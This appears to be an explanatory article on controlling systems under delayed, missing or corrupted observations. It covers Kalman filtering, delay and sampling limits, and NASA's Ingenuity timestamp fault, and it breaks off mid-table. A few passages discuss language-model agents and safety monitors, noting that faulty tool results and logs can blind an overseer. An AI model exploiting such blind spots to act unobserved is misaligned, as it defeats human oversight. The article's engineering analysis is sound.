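# Monitoring and control of AI systems under delayed, sparse or corrupted observations

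## What are delayed, missing and corrupted observations?

An observation is the information a system receives about the state of the world it acts on. A thermostat receives a temperature reading, and a language model that books travel receives text from a reservation service. An observation fault occurs when an observation arrives late, never arrives, or has false content. Control engineers have long treated delay as a cause of instability. Observation faults also matter for AI systems, which increasingly act on data from sensors and software tools without anyone checking each step. Their supervisors also depend on observations, which can have the same faults.

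### The feedback loop

In a system that keeps a server room cool, the process is the room itself, including the air and the servers that heat it. A sensor at the front of a rack measures the air temperature once a minute, and each value is a reading. The building's network is the channel that carries the readings to a computer. There, an estimator uses the readings so far to produce a state estimate, which is the best current guess of the true temperature, with a measure of its uncertainty. The controller compares that estimate with the target and computes a command, using a rule that maps sensor signals to actuator signals, which the University of Illinois' *Components of a Control System* calls a control law. The actuator, a cooling unit, carries out the command, and a minute later the sensor measures the result.

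IEEE's *Feedback control* explains why engineers build systems this way. The controller's command depends on the gap between the desired and measured values, so the loop can correct disturbances that its designer never anticipated, such as a door left open. This correction depends on the measurement. AI already acts as the controller in some real systems of this kind. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes one at Google that takes a snapshot from thousands of sensors every five minutes, predicts how possible actions would affect energy use, and sends the best permitted actions back to the data centre.

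The room changes continuously, but the computer measures and acts only at separate instants, so together they form a sampled-data system. The time between readings is the sampling period. Between readings the cooling unit keeps running on the last command, which is called a zero-order hold. *Data-Driven Modeling of Global Bifurcations and Chaos in a Mechanical System* (2026) points out that this alone delays control, because just before the next reading the command is based on data a full period old. If measurement and processing delay each command until the next sampling instant, the data behind it are between one and two periods old while it is in use. How much this matters depends on how fast the process changes. Hourly readings would be sparse observations for a room that can warm by half a degree a minute, but ample for a wine cellar, where the temperature changes slowly.

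The simplest useful model of such a process has one variable:

$$x(k+1) = a\,x(k) + b\,u(k) + w(k)$$

Here $x(k)$ is the temperature at minute $k$, in degrees above the target, $u(k)$ is the extra cooling, and $w(k)$ is random noise that stands for everything the model omits. Without control, a deviation is multiplied by $a$ each minute, so it fades if $a$ is below 1 and grows if $a$ is above 1. The effect of one unit of cooling is $b$. In an invented but reasonable example, the target is 24°C, $a = 1$, $b = -0.5$, and the controller adds one unit of cooling for each degree that the reading is above the target. The deviation then halves each minute.

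### One series of readings, damaged four ways

Suppose the room is at 28°C at minute 0. That is one degree above the top of the recommended range for air entering a server, which ENERGY STAR's *Raise the Temperature* gives as 18 to 27°C (64.4 to 80.6°F). Without noise, the loop behaves as follows.

| Fault | Readings received, minutes 0 to 4 (°C) | True temperature, minutes 0 to 4 (°C) |
|---|---|---|
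| None | 28, 26, 25, 24.5, 24.25 | 28, 26, 25, 24.5, 24.25 |
| Late by a minute, from minute 1 | 28, 28, 26, 24, 23 | 28, 26, 24, 23, 23 |
| Missing at minutes 1 and 2 | 28, none, none, 22, 23 | 28, 26, 24, 22, 23 |
| Outlier at minute 2 | 28, 26, 85, 21, 22.5 | 28, 26, 25, 21, 22.5 |
| Two degrees low, from minute 1 | 28, 24, 24, 24, 24 | 28, 26, 26, 26, 26 |

Late readings make the controller cool a room that has already cooled. At minute 1 the old value of 28 arrives again, so the controller repeats the full amount of cooling and the temperature falls past the target to 23. Such readings are stale observations, which were correct when the sensor took them but out of date when the controller used them. The temperature swings shrink over time here, but with the same control law and a lag of three minutes they would grow, so a control loop is stable only up to a certain delay.

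When a reading is missing, the software must still issue a command. The table assumes that it repeats the last one. *Optimal Control for Discrete-time NCSs with Input Delay and Markovian Packet Losses* (2020) calls this the hold-input strategy, compares it with applying a command of zero, and concludes that holding is better in most cases, especially while a system is still moving towards its target. After one lost reading in the server room, holding brings the temperature to the target of 24°C, while zero extra cooling leaves it at 26°C. After two, the temperatures are 22°C and 26°C, equally far from the target. After three, they are 20°C and 26°C, so holding is worse. The paper also mentions a variant that deletes a held command once it is too old, which is consistent with these results.

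An outlier is a reading much further from the true value than ordinary noise would explain. The reading of 85 calls for 61 units of extra cooling. Even if the unit can deliver at most 8, the room drops four degrees in one minute and needs several more minutes to recover. Checking readings against the permitted range would have caught the 85, but would not catch a reading of 29.

A corrupted observation is one with false content, whether through accident or an adversary's act. If the sensor reads two degrees low, for example, its readings stay at the 24°C target while the loop holds the room at 26°C indefinitely. A sensor stuck at 24°C would produce the same readings, but two corruptions that look identical at first can have very different effects later. Suppose new servers start to heat the room by half a degree a minute. The offset sensor's readings still rise as the room warms, so the loop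 responds and the temperature settles at 27°C. The stuck sensor gives the loop no feedback, so the room would reach 35°C after eighteen minutes. According to ENERGY STAR, that is the highest inlet temperature for which most recent equipment is rated.

### Noise, faults and their causes

No sensor is exact, and a controller has to live with some scatter. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026), a test suite for prediction models, treats a noise floor as part of every measurement and defines its faults separately. Its noise has a standard deviation of up to 1, its "drift" adds a constant offset of up to 0.75, and its "spike" adds an impulse of up to 7.5 at a single instant. So the largest offset is smaller than the largest noise, and size alone cannot separate a fault from noise. What makes an offset harmful is that it persists, whereas noise largely cancels over many readings.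 A workable distinction is that noise is the scatter the designer expected and described with a variance, and a fault is a departure from that description. On this view an unusually noisy sensor is faulty too, and *Tureis* (2026), a study of smart-home sensors, does list high noise as a fault, alongside outliers, spikes, stuck values and drift. (Drift there means a slow, growing deviation. The vocabulary is not settled.)

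Any of these faults can also be either explicit or silent. An explicit fault produces a signal, such as an error message, while a silent fault looks like a normal observation. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) applies this distinction to language models that use software tools. A timeout, a missing tool or a renamed parameter returns an error, but a wrong value in the right format does not. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a silent error more exactly, as a result that differs from the correct one in a way that matters to the task, yet is plausible, fits the expected format and carries no failure signal.

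Zhang and colleagues classed stale values as silent errors but left them out of their benchmark, because recognising one takes earlier or time-stamped evidence that their agents did not have. A timestamp can therefore make a silent fault explicit. Software can also hide an explicit fault. If a sensor stops sending, a receiver that expects one reading a minute can detect the gap, unless some layer in between fills it with the last value. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists two similar faults in cars: slow on-board processing that yields outdated lists of targets, and firmware filters that discard valid detections. If a filter discards every detection, the downstream software receives the same empty list as it would on a clear road.

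The cause of a fault determines which defences work. The simplest assumption is that a channel loses each message independently, with a fixed probability. Real channels often lose messages in bursts. *Kalman Filtering over Gilbert-Elliott Channels* (2014) describes the usual model of this, a channel that switches at random between a good state and a bad one, each of which tends to last. *AgentComm-Bench* (2026) uses simulated cooperating robots to test a common remedy, sending every message twice. At 40% independent loss, duplication raised the share of waypoints reached from 55.0% to 86.1%, since both copies are lost only 16% of the time. In the bad state of the bursty channel, which loses 95% of messages, both copies are lost about 90% of the time. Duplication still helped overall on that channel, but far less than the independent model would suggest.

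An adversary is worse than either because it can choose when to interfere and what value to report. Average past losses therefore give no bound on future harm. A sensible attacker sends a plausible reading such as 24, not an obviously wrong one such as 85.

### Estimating the state

The estimator's usual tool is the Kalman filter, which combines the model's prediction with the reading and weights each by its uncertainty. Suppose the reading is $y(k) = x(k) + v(k)$, where the sensor noise $v$ has variance $R$ and the process noise $w$ has variance $Q$. The filter stores an estimate $\hat{x}$ and its variance $P$, and repeats four steps:

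1. Predict. The model gives $\hat{x}^- = a\hat{x} + bu$, and the uncertainty becomes $P^- = a^2P + Q$.
2. Compare. The difference between reading and prediction, $y - \hat{x}^-$, is the innovation.
3. Correct. With the gain $K = P^-/(P^- + R)$, the new estimate is $\hat{x} = \hat{x}^- + K(y - \hat{x}^-)$.
4. Update the variance: $P = (1 - K)P^-$.

In *A simple derivation of the Kalman filter*, Chiani, Petris and Win (2026) obtain these equations from ordinary least squares, without assuming that the noise follows a bell curve. They do assume that the model and the command are known exactly, apart from the noise.

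In the server room, let $Q = 0.1$ and $R = 0.2$, so the standard deviation of the sensor noise is a little under half a degree. At minute 0 the estimate is 28.0 with variance 0.1, and the controller orders four units of cooling. The prediction for minute 1 is 26.0 with variance 0.2. The sensor then reads 26.6. The gain is one half, so the estimate moves to 26.3 and its variance returns to 0.1.

If a reading is lost, the filter performs only the first step. The estimate follows the model and the variance grows by 0.1 for each missing minute, so after two losses the next reading gets a weight of two thirds. If $a$ is above 1, each missing minute also scales up the variance, which can grow without limit if too many readings are lost.

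A false reading can shift the estimate without affecting the variance. With a prediction of 25, the outlier of 85 would move the estimate to 55, but $P$ would be the same as for an accurate reading, because it depends only on $a$, $Q$, $R$ and which readings arrived. Likewise, a sensor that settles two degrees low will pull the estimate down while the variance stays at 0.1. *A Kalman Filter Based Approach to NV Diamond Data Fusion* (2026), which runs this one-variable filter with $a = 1$ on temperature readings, explicitly assumes that errors at different times are uncorrelated, which is not true of such a sensor. One alternative is to choose between sources instead of blending them. In *Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning* (2021), one neural network predicts the temperature from past data, and a second picks either that prediction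 or the raw reading, whichever it rates as more trustworthy.

The filter can also estimate quantities that no sensor measures. Chiani and colleagues give the example of a robot that moves at about 4 metres per second and measures only its position. When the first reading falls 0.2 metres short of the prediction, the filter also lowers its speed estimate, to about 3.9 metres per second.

### Learning agents and language-model agents

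A person wrote the server room's control law, but in reinforcement learning an agent learns one by trial and error. The standard setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of the next state given the current state and action, and a reward, a number that scores each step. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it has observed. The agent searches for a policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, treat building cooling as a Markov decision process. Their state is 50 sensor measurements taken every five minutes, an action sets 12 values, and the reward is the negative of the energy used. The system cut energy use by about 9% and 13% at two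 sites.

The Markov assumption is that the current state and action contain everything relevant to what comes next. Under partial observability, the agent receives only an incomplete or indirect view of the state, and the assumption fails for what it can see. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (Alves Neto, 2026) classes delay as a form of partial observability. In the server room, a minute-old reading of 26 means that the room is now at 24 if the last command was four units of cooling, and still at 26 if it was zero. A policy that uses only the reading cannot distinguish these cases, while one that also uses the last command can. Luo and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they use "state" and "observation" interchangeably, although their measurements may not satisfy the Markov assumption. This is common practice, but it hides the difference between the two,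 which is what causes harm when observations are faulty.

A language model by itself maps a context, mostly text, to an output. A language-model agent puts the model in a loop with the outside world, and the software around the model is called the harness. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (Pan, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes the harness as controlling what the model sees, which tools it may call, how observations return to it and when the run may stop. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the harness into six parts, including an observation interface, an action interface and a verification layer. In terms of the server room, tool results are the readings, and the harness supplies the channel and the link to the actuator. There is usually no Kalman filter, and each result is added to the text of earlier results. A price that the agent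 looked up at step 3 is still there at step 30, with no indication of its age unless the harness adds one.

### Observations, rewards and oversight signals

An agent acts on observations and learns from a reward, while people or other programs monitor it through separate signals such as alarms and logs. A fault in the reward may not change the agent's behaviour until it is retrained. Luo and colleagues retrained their model every day. In a system like theirs, if an energy meter read low whenever one chiller ran, the policy would favour that chiller more from the next day on, even if every temperature reading was correct.

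Oversight is often provided by a safety monitor, a component that watches a system and can warn, block or override it. Gamble and Gao report that at Google's data centres, the local control system checks each AI action against its own constraints, and operators can fall back on conventional rules at any time. The building systems that Luo and colleagues worked with could also change an action before it reached the equipment. This protects the equipment, but it can create a new observation fault. If the change isn't reported to the estimator, its predictions will be based on a command that was never carried out.

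A monitor also needs its own source of observations. If it reads the same thermometer as the controller, an offset of two degrees misleads both. Adding a second thermometer is an easy fix, but language-model agents have no equally easy one. The record of what such an agent did, as Kraishan notes, is the log of its tool calls, and the log stores a false result in the same form as a true one. A reviewer who has only the log therefore has no more information than the agent had.

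## How much delay can a feedback loop tolerate?

The server room's control loop worked with readings one minute late, but not three minutes late. The longest delay a loop can tolerate depends on how strongly the controller reacts and how fast the process would diverge without control. It also depends, more than one might expect, on whether the controller has a correct record of each reading's age.

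### Why correcting an old error overshoots

The calculation is easiest if the controller measures and acts continuously, with a fixed delay $\tau$:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -k\,x(t-\tau)$$

As before, $x$ is the deviation from the target, and the gain $k$ sets how fast the loop removes it. In the server room, where each degree of deviation produces half a degree of cooling per minute, $k$ is 0.5 per minute. A process that adds up the commands it receives, as this one does, is called an integrator. The delay is the total time from the measurement to the resulting action, including the time that software or a language model spends computing.

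Suppose the room is too warm and cooling down. When it reaches the target of 24°C, the controller is still using a reading that the sensor took $\tau$ earlier, when the room was warmer, so the cooling continues. The cooling stops only when the 24°C reading arrives, and by then the room is too cold. The loop applies a total correction of $k\tau$ times the original deviation before the readings show any effect. If $k\tau$ is small enough, each swing is smaller than the one before.

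To find the exact limit, one tries a solution of the form $x = e^{\lambda t}$, which turns the equation into $\lambda = -k e^{-\lambda\tau}$. The deviation dies out if every solution $\lambda$ has a negative real part, and grows if any has a positive one. On the border between the two, $\lambda = i\omega$, which is a steady oscillation, and the equation splits into $k\cos(\omega\tau) = 0$ and $\omega = k\sin(\omega\tau)$. The shortest delay that satisfies both has $\omega\tau = \pi/2$ and $\omega = k$. The loop is therefore stable only if

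$$k\tau < \frac{\pi}{2} \approx 1.57$$

*Delayed control driven oscillations in plant roots* (2026) derives the same limit for a biological loop and calculates that, at the limit, the loop oscillates with a period of $4\tau$. The readings are then a quarter of a cycle old, so the correction is strongest just as the deviation passes through zero, which sustains the oscillation. If a loop of this kind oscillates with a period of about four times its delay, it is probably close to its limit.

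As delay grows, a feedback loop starts to overshoot well before it becomes unstable. According to *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (2020), a constant initial deviation fades smoothly as long as $k\tau$ is at most $1/e$, about 0.37. Between $1/e$ and $\pi/2$, the system swings around the target with shrinking amplitude, and above $\pi/2$ the swings grow without bound. *On the Instability and Critical Damping Conditions* (2014) derives both thresholds with elementary mathematics. At the server room's gain, the delay must be at most 44 seconds for smooth recovery and less than 3.1 minutes for stability.

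A controller that samples has different limits, because it holds each command until the next reading.

| When the controller gets its readings | Stable if | Limit at $k$ = 0.5 per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Continuously, each $\tau$ old | $k\tau < \pi/2$ | $\tau$ under 3.1 minutes |
| Every $T$, with no further delay | $kT < 2$ | $T$ under 4 minutes |
| Every $T$, one sample late | $kT < 1$ | $T$ under 2 minutes |

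With fresh readings, each period multiplies the deviation by $1 - kT$. If $kT$ is 1, a single step removes the deviation. Between 1 and 2, the temperature overshoots the target each time, but by less and less. At exactly 2, it swings back and forth by the same amount forever. With readings every four minutes, for example, a room at 28°C would cool to 20°C and then warm to 28°C again. With readings every five minutes, the swings would grow, taking the room from 28°C to 18°C and then to 33°C.

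Adding one more sample of delay changes the rule to $x(n+1) = x(n) - kT\,x(n-1)$. Trying $x(n) = z^n$ gives $z^2 - z + kT = 0$. The product of the two roots is $kT$, and when $kT$ exceeds 0.25 they are a complex pair, each of magnitude $\sqrt{kT}$. The deviation therefore shrinks only if $kT$ is below 1. The same method gives a limit of 0.62 for a lag of two samples and 0.45 for three. The server room's $kT$ is 0.5, so its loop remains stable with a lag of two minutes but not three.

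Sampling can be approximated as an ordinary delay of half a period, the average extra age of the data behind a held command, but this is accurate only for some loops. When readings arrive one sample late, the average age is $1.5T$, which predicts a limit of 1.05, close to the true 1. When readings are fresh, the average age is $0.5T$, which predicts 3.14 against the true 2, a dangerous overestimate.

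An integrator under feedback control can remain stable with any delay if the designer accepts a slow response. With readings an hour old, the server room's controller would need a gain below 0.026 per minute. Even without the delay, a loop with that gain would take 38 minutes to remove 63% of a deviation.

### Processes that run away

Reducing the gain stops working when the process is unstable by itself. Suppose that hotter servers draw more power, so that any deviation grows by about 10% a minute unless the cooling responds. With growth rate $a$, here 0.1 per minute, the loop becomes

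$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a\,x(t) - k\,x(t-\tau)$$

Even without delay, the gain must now exceed $a$. A rough argument shows what delay adds. While the deviation changes slowly, the old value $x(t-\tau)$ is approximately $x(t) - \tau\,dx/dt$. Substituting this gives

$$(1-k\tau)\frac{dx}{dt} = -(k-a)\,x$$

which decays only if $k$ is above $a$ and below $1/\tau$. No gain meets both conditions unless $a\tau$ is below 1.

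This argument is only accurate for gains close to $a$, but Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025), in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*, confirm its conclusion with the exact limit for any gain:

$$\tau_{\max} = \frac{\arccos(a/k)}{\sqrt{k^2-a^2}}$$

This rises towards $1/a$ as the gain falls towards $a$, and never reaches it. It was common knowledge that a long enough delay can destabilise a given controller. Their point is that one threshold applies to all proportional controllers at once. For the room with $a = 0.1$, the limit is ten minutes, and getting near it is expensive:

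| Gain $k$ (per minute) | Longest delay that it tolerates | Time to remove 63% of a deviation, without delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| 0.2 | 6.0 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 0.11 | 9.4 minutes | 100 minutes |

Some processes tolerate much less delay. Kunisch and Rodrigues note that for systems governed by wave-like (hyperbolic) equations, an arbitrarily small delay can cause a normally stabilising controller to destabilise the system.

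Infrequent but fresh readings are less harmful than old ones. If the controller gets a current reading every $T$ and holds its command in between, some gain keeps the system stable however long $T$ is, but that gain must lie between $a$ and $a\coth(aT/2)$. With half an hour between readings, the range is 0.100 to 0.110 per minute, so a designer who aimed for the middle and misjudged the cooling unit's strength by 5% could lose control of the room's temperature.

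### Running a model forward to the present

A proportional controller treats an old reading as if it described the present. If the delay is known, a predictor can do better. It takes the old reading and uses a model to calculate what has happened since. For a process $dx/dt = ax + bu$, the estimate of the current state is

$$\hat{x}(t) = e^{a\tau}x(t-\tau) + \int_{t-\tau}^{t} e^{a(t-s)}\,b\,u(s)\,ds$$

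The first term is what the old deviation would have grown to without control. The second adds the effect of every command issued since the measurement, using the controller's own records. Kunisch and Rodrigues use the same formula for commands that take effect late, predicting from the present into the future. They apply it to an estimate of the state, since sensors rarely measure the whole state.

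A predictor stabilizes the original server room, where readings three minutes old made the simple control law diverge. The room has been at 28°C for a while when the controller orders four units of cooling. A minute later the newest reading is still 28. The predictor subtracts two degrees for the command already sent and gets 26, so the controller orders two units, which is correct. The next two predictions are 25 and 24.5. The temperature follows exactly the path it would have followed with instant readings, so the designer can choose the gain as if there were no delay.

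The controller still cannot detect anything unexpected that happened in the last three minutes, such as someone opening a door, because the old data don't reflect it. Any error in the old reading also grows by a factor of $e^{a\tau}$ when it is used to predict the present. In the room where $a$ is 0.1, a half-degree error becomes 1.4 degrees after ten minutes and 10 degrees after thirty. Errors in the model compound in the same way. If the true growth rate is 0.11, a thirty-minute prediction underestimates the uncontrolled growth by a quarter. Karafyllis and Krstic (2012), in *Robust Predictor Feedback for Discrete-Time Systems with Input Delays*, show with simple examples that a predictor-based loop becomes more sensitive to modelling errors as the delay increases, and propose a redesigned controller that reduces the effect.

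A cleverer design can't remove this exponential growth. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, model a person who balances a stick on one palm. An upright stick falls away from the vertical at a rate $p$, which plays the role of $a$. They prove that whatever the controller does, the loop amplifies measurement noise at some frequency by at least

$$e^{p\tau}$$

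The rate is about $\sqrt{g/l}$, where $g$ is gravitational acceleration and $l$ is two thirds of the stick's length. With a typical human delay of 0.3 seconds, the factor is at least 2.6 for a stick of 1.5 metres and at least 6 for one of 40 centimetres. Shorter sticks are also harder to balance in practice. The bound is higher if the person looks at a low point on the stick. So a loop can be stable despite its delay and still shake too much to be useful.

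### One controller for a range of delays

This kind of predictor is built for one delay. Often the designer knows only that the delay will stay below some maximum, and wants a controller that works for every delay in that range. The delay margin of a controller is the largest $\tau$ such that the loop is stable for every delay from zero to $\tau$. The maximum delay margin of a process is the largest delay margin that any linear, time-invariant controller can achieve, including controllers with internal memory that are much more complex than proportional feedback.

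Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist (2018), in *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation*, review what theorists have proved about it. A process that is stable without control has no limit, because the controller can do nothing. For an unstable one, Middleton and colleagues had found an upper bound. If the process has a pair of unstable modes $re^{\pm i\theta}$, where $r$ is their speed and $\theta$ says how strongly they oscillate, then the maximum delay margin is at most

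$$\frac{1}{r}\left(\pi\sin\theta + 2\max\{\cos\theta,\ \theta\sin\theta\}\right)$$

For pure exponential growth, $\theta$ is zero and the bound is $2/a$, twice the limit for proportional feedback. In the room where $a$ is 0.1, that is twenty minutes. A process that oscillates without growing can have a margin of up to $2\pi/r$, one full period of its oscillation. The bound is exact when the process has only one real unstable mode or one complex-conjugate pair of them. The limit can be lower if the process first reacts in the wrong direction. In one example from Ringh and colleagues, this lowers it from 18.5 to 18.3.

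An upper bound only rules out delays that are too long. Guaranteeing that a loop can tolerate a given delay requires a lower bound. Ringh and colleagues compute lower bounds by checking whether a certain matrix is positive definite for a candidate delay, then trying a longer or shorter one. In some of their examples, the result comes very close to the upper bound. *An analytic interpolation approach to stability margins with emphasis on time delay* (2019) described finding the exact limit for processes in general as an unsolved problem, unlike the equivalent problems for errors in gain or phase.

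The limit of $2/a$ is consistent with the previous section, where a predictor could in principle handle a delay of thirty minutes in the same room, because that delay was known. By this theorem, a fixed linear controller that is stable at thirty minutes must be unstable at some shorter delay. Readings that arrive sooner than expected can therefore destabilize the loop, just as late readings can.

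It is easy to calculate what a wrong delay does to a predictor. Suppose the designer set it to $\tau$ but the readings are really $\tau'$ old. In the original server room, where $a$ is zero, the error in the estimate is

$$\hat{x}(t) - x(t) = x(t-\tau') - x(t-\tau)$$

The error is the change in temperature between the actual and assumed times of measurement. A timing mistake has no effect while the temperature is steady. When the temperature is falling by two degrees a minute, a one-minute mistake produces a two-degree error, and the controller reacts to it. At the server room's gain, this causes some wobble, but the loop stays stable.

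*An LMI Condition for the Robustness of Constant-Delay Linear Predictor Feedback* (2019) observes that most published predictor designs assume perfect real-time knowledge of the delay. However, Bekiaris-Liberis and Krstic (2012) prove in *Robustness of Nonlinear Predictor Feedback Laws to Time- and State-Dependent Delay Perturbations* that the loop remains stable if the unknown part of the delay is small and changes slowly. Their examples are a motor controlled through a network and two robots linked for remote operation. For linear systems, *Delay-Robustness of Linear Predictor Feedback Without Restriction on Delay Rate* (2012) removes the requirement that the unknown part change slowly and gives inequalities that an engineer can check directly.

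### Sampling as a delay that rises and resets

Sampling also produces a delay that changes, but in a known pattern. Between readings, the data behind the command age from zero to $T$, and then a new reading resets their age to zero. A controller $u = Kx(t_k)$ that uses the reading from time $t_k$ is therefore the same as

$$u(t) = K\,x(t-\tau(t)), \qquad \tau(t) = t - t_k$$

This rewriting lets engineers apply the mathematics of delayed systems to sampled ones. They want to find the maximum sampling interval, the largest $T$ such that the loop is stable for any sequence of readings with gaps no longer than $T$. Allowing unequal gaps matters because a loop with several state variables can be stable at each of two constant sampling periods but unstable when it alternates between them.

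Berberich, Wildhagen and colleagues (2020), in *Data-driven analysis and control of continuous-time systems under aperiodic sampling*, use a version of the method that Fridman published in 2010. It looks for an energy-like quantity that always decreases:

$$V = x^\top P x + (T-\tau)\int_{t-\tau}^{t} \dot{x}(s)^\top R\,\dot{x}(s)\,ds$$

The first term measures the size of the deviation. The second measures how much the state has moved since the last reading, weighted by the time left until the deadline for the next. The second term is zero immediately after each reading, so a new reading cannot make $V$ jump upwards. If positive definite matrices $P$ and $R$ exist for which $V$ keeps falling, the deviation goes to zero.

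The condition for $V$ to fall depends linearly on $\tau$, so checking it at the two ends, $\tau = 0$ and $\tau = T$, covers every value in between. Each end gives a linear matrix inequality, which requires a matrix built from the unknowns to be negative definite. Standard software can solve such problems efficiently. The engineer picks a value of $T$, runs the solver to look for suitable matrices, and adjusts $T$ to find the largest value for which the solver succeeds. That value is a guaranteed interval, but the true maximum may be longer because the method considers only energy functions of this form.

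A standard benchmark shows how conservative the guarantee is. The process has a position and a speed, slight friction, and a controller with fixed gains. The exact limit is easy to compute for equally spaced readings, because the same matrix maps the state at each reading to the state at the next, and the loop is stable as long as every eigenvalue of that matrix has a magnitude below 1.

| Method | Longest interval | Equal spacing needed? |
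|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 1.7294 | Yes |
| Looped functional | 1.7239 | No |
| Fridman's inequalities | 1.62 | No |
| Noisy data, noise up to 0.001 | 1.59 | No |
| Noisy data, noise up to 0.01 | 1.38 | No |
| Noisy data, noise up to 0.05 | 0.67 | No |

The second line comes from *A looped-functional approach for robust stability analysis of linear impulsive systems* (2012), which uses an energy function that may rise between readings as long as it has fallen by the next one. The result is within 0.4% of the exact limit for equal spacing. Because an irregular sampler might produce equal spacing, the true maximum for irregular sampling must lie between 1.7239 and 1.7294. Irregular timing therefore barely reduces the longest tolerable gap on this benchmark. *Global Stability Analysis of Nonlinear Sampled-Data Systems using Convex Methods* (2014) reports a similar result for one nonlinear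 example and calls it surprising. These two examples suggest, but don't establish, that the longest gap usually matters more than the variation between gaps.

The last three lines show results from Berberich and colleagues' own method, which needs no model of the process. They took 100 noisy measurements of the state, its rate of change and the command. Assuming a bound on the noise, they constructed the set of all linear models that could have produced these data, and required the inequalities to hold for every model in the set. More noise makes the set larger and the guaranteed interval shorter. With little noise, the interval is only 2% shorter than the one from Fridman's inequalities, which use a model. At the highest noise level, it is less than half as long. Changing the controller as well as the interval helped considerably, which makes sense because this process does not diverge when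 left alone, so a gentler controller can tolerate longer intervals. *Data-driven Control of Dynamic Event-triggered Systems with Delays* (2021) extends this kind of analysis to sampling and transmission delay together, and calculates which combinations are safe.

In *Is Data All That Matters?*, Römer, Brunke and colleagues (2024) study the minimum control frequency, the lowest update rate at which a controller can keep a system stable. They trained a Gaussian process, a statistical model that reports its own uncertainty, on flight data from a simulated quadrotor, then looked for a controller that was stable for all the dynamics within that uncertainty. With too little data, no such controller existed at any frequency. Once there was enough data for one to exist, adding more cut the minimum frequency by two thirds. A higher frequency could also make up for having less data. With 400 training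 points and 24 updates a second, the controller performed as well as with 800 points and 18 updates a second. The stability guarantee covers only the linearised dynamics and holds with a probability of about 94%, but the simulated quadrotor was stable from every starting point they tried.

A bound that covers irregular sampling also gives a simple way to prepare for faults. Karafyllis and Kravaris (2007), in *Robust Global Stabilizability by Means of Sampled-Data Control with Positive Sampling Rate*, suggest designing a controller that is stable for any gap up to two seconds and then sampling every second. A single missed reading produces a two-second gap, which the design already covers. (Long runs of losses need the different analysis that comes next.)

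### When the timestamps are wrong

In a network, delays vary from one message to the next. *LQ-Optimal Sample-Data Control under Stochastic Delays* (Wakaiki, Ogura and Hespanha, 2018) describes two ways to deal with this. The first is to hold every message until the longest possible delay has passed. This makes the delay constant and known, but wastes a lot of time if the longest delay is much longer than the average. The second is to timestamp each measurement, so that the controller can calculate the actual delay from its own clock and adjust its command. This is more efficient, but relies completely on the timestamps. The paper's own controller uses the second method, for delays shorter than one sampling period.

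NASA's Ingenuity helicopter shows what can happen when they are wrong. On 22 May 2021, during its sixth flight on Mars, it was 10 metres up and travelling at 4 metres a second when it began to tilt back and forth. NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*, by the chief pilot Håvard Grip, explains the cause. The helicopter estimates its motion mainly from an inertial unit, which measures acceleration and rotation. The control system uses these estimates to adjust the rotors 500 times a second. Small errors in the inertial data add up, so a camera that points at the ground corrects the estimates 30 times a second. For each image, the navigation software performs three steps:

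1. It reads the timestamp to find out when the camera took the image.
2. It predicts where known features of the ground, such as rocks and ripples in the sand, should have appeared at that time.
3. It compares the prediction with the image and uses the difference to correct position, speed and tilt.

This is the Kalman filter's cycle of predicting, comparing and correcting, with the timestamp as an extra input. The camera's images always arrive a little late, but this does no harm if the timestamps are correct, because the software compares each image with its prediction for the moment the image was taken.

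About 54 seconds into the flight, a glitch lost one image and gave every later image an inaccurate timestamp. The lost image alone would hardly have mattered, since the inertial unit can easily cover a gap of a fifteenth of a second. But the wrong timestamps made the software compare each image with a prediction for the wrong time and correct errors that did not exist. As with the mistimed predictor in the server room, the size of these false errors depends on how fast the craft is moving. At 4 metres a second, a timestamp one frame off would misplace the ground by 13 centimetres. Tilting also moves the ground in the camera's view, so each swing probably produced new false errors, which led to further swings. The helicopter rolled and pitched by more than 20 degrees, with large control inputs and spikes in power use.

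In the first section's terms, a brief loss had become a lasting silent fault. The images were genuine and their timestamps looked normal, but the software still treated the delay as known when it no longer was.

Ingenuity still landed safely, within about 5 metres of its intended spot. Grip credits the stability margin that engineers had built into the flight control system to allow for substantial errors, including errors in timing. Earlier flights had never fully needed that margin. The rotors, actuators and power system also met the extra demand.

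The other protection was that the software stops using camera images in the last phase of descent. The engineers had chosen this for a different reason, to keep the motion estimate smooth near the ground. Once the software stopped using the images, the false corrections ended, and the helicopter stopped oscillating, levelled out and touched down at the planned speed. Ignoring the camera works only for a short time, because errors accumulate on inertial data alone. Over a longer flight, the helicopter would eventually have lost track of its position.

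## How many readings can be lost before an estimate fails?

Ingenuity could land without its camera because its estimate of its own motion got worse slowly. Whether a system can tolerate a gap in its readings depends on how fast its uncertainty grows and how soon the next reading arrives. Theorists have found exact limits on how many readings can be lost when the losses are random. It is less clear what happens when a real system exceeds those limits.

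### How uncertainty grows in a gap

For each missed reading, the variance of a Kalman filter's estimate follows the prediction rule from the first section:

$$P_{\text{next}} = a^2P + Q$$

Take a process in which a deviation grows by a factor of $a = 1.2$ each step, the process noise has variance $Q = 1$, and the starting variance is 1. Over five missed readings, the variance rises to 2.4, 4.5, 7.5, 11.8 and then 18.0. The standard deviation, which is in the same units as the state, rises from 1 to 4.2. After ten missed readings it is 11.

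If $a$ is 1, as in the original server room, the variance rises by only $Q$ per step and reaches 6 after five steps. If $a$ is 0.8, the variance stays below 2.8 however long the gap lasts, because old errors shrink at each step.

These figures are for an estimator that predicts with a correct model. Simpler software often keeps the last value or substitutes zero. Suppose that the last estimate was 10, nothing controls the process, and five readings go missing:

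| Method | Estimate after five steps | Typical (root-mean-square) error |
|---|---|---|
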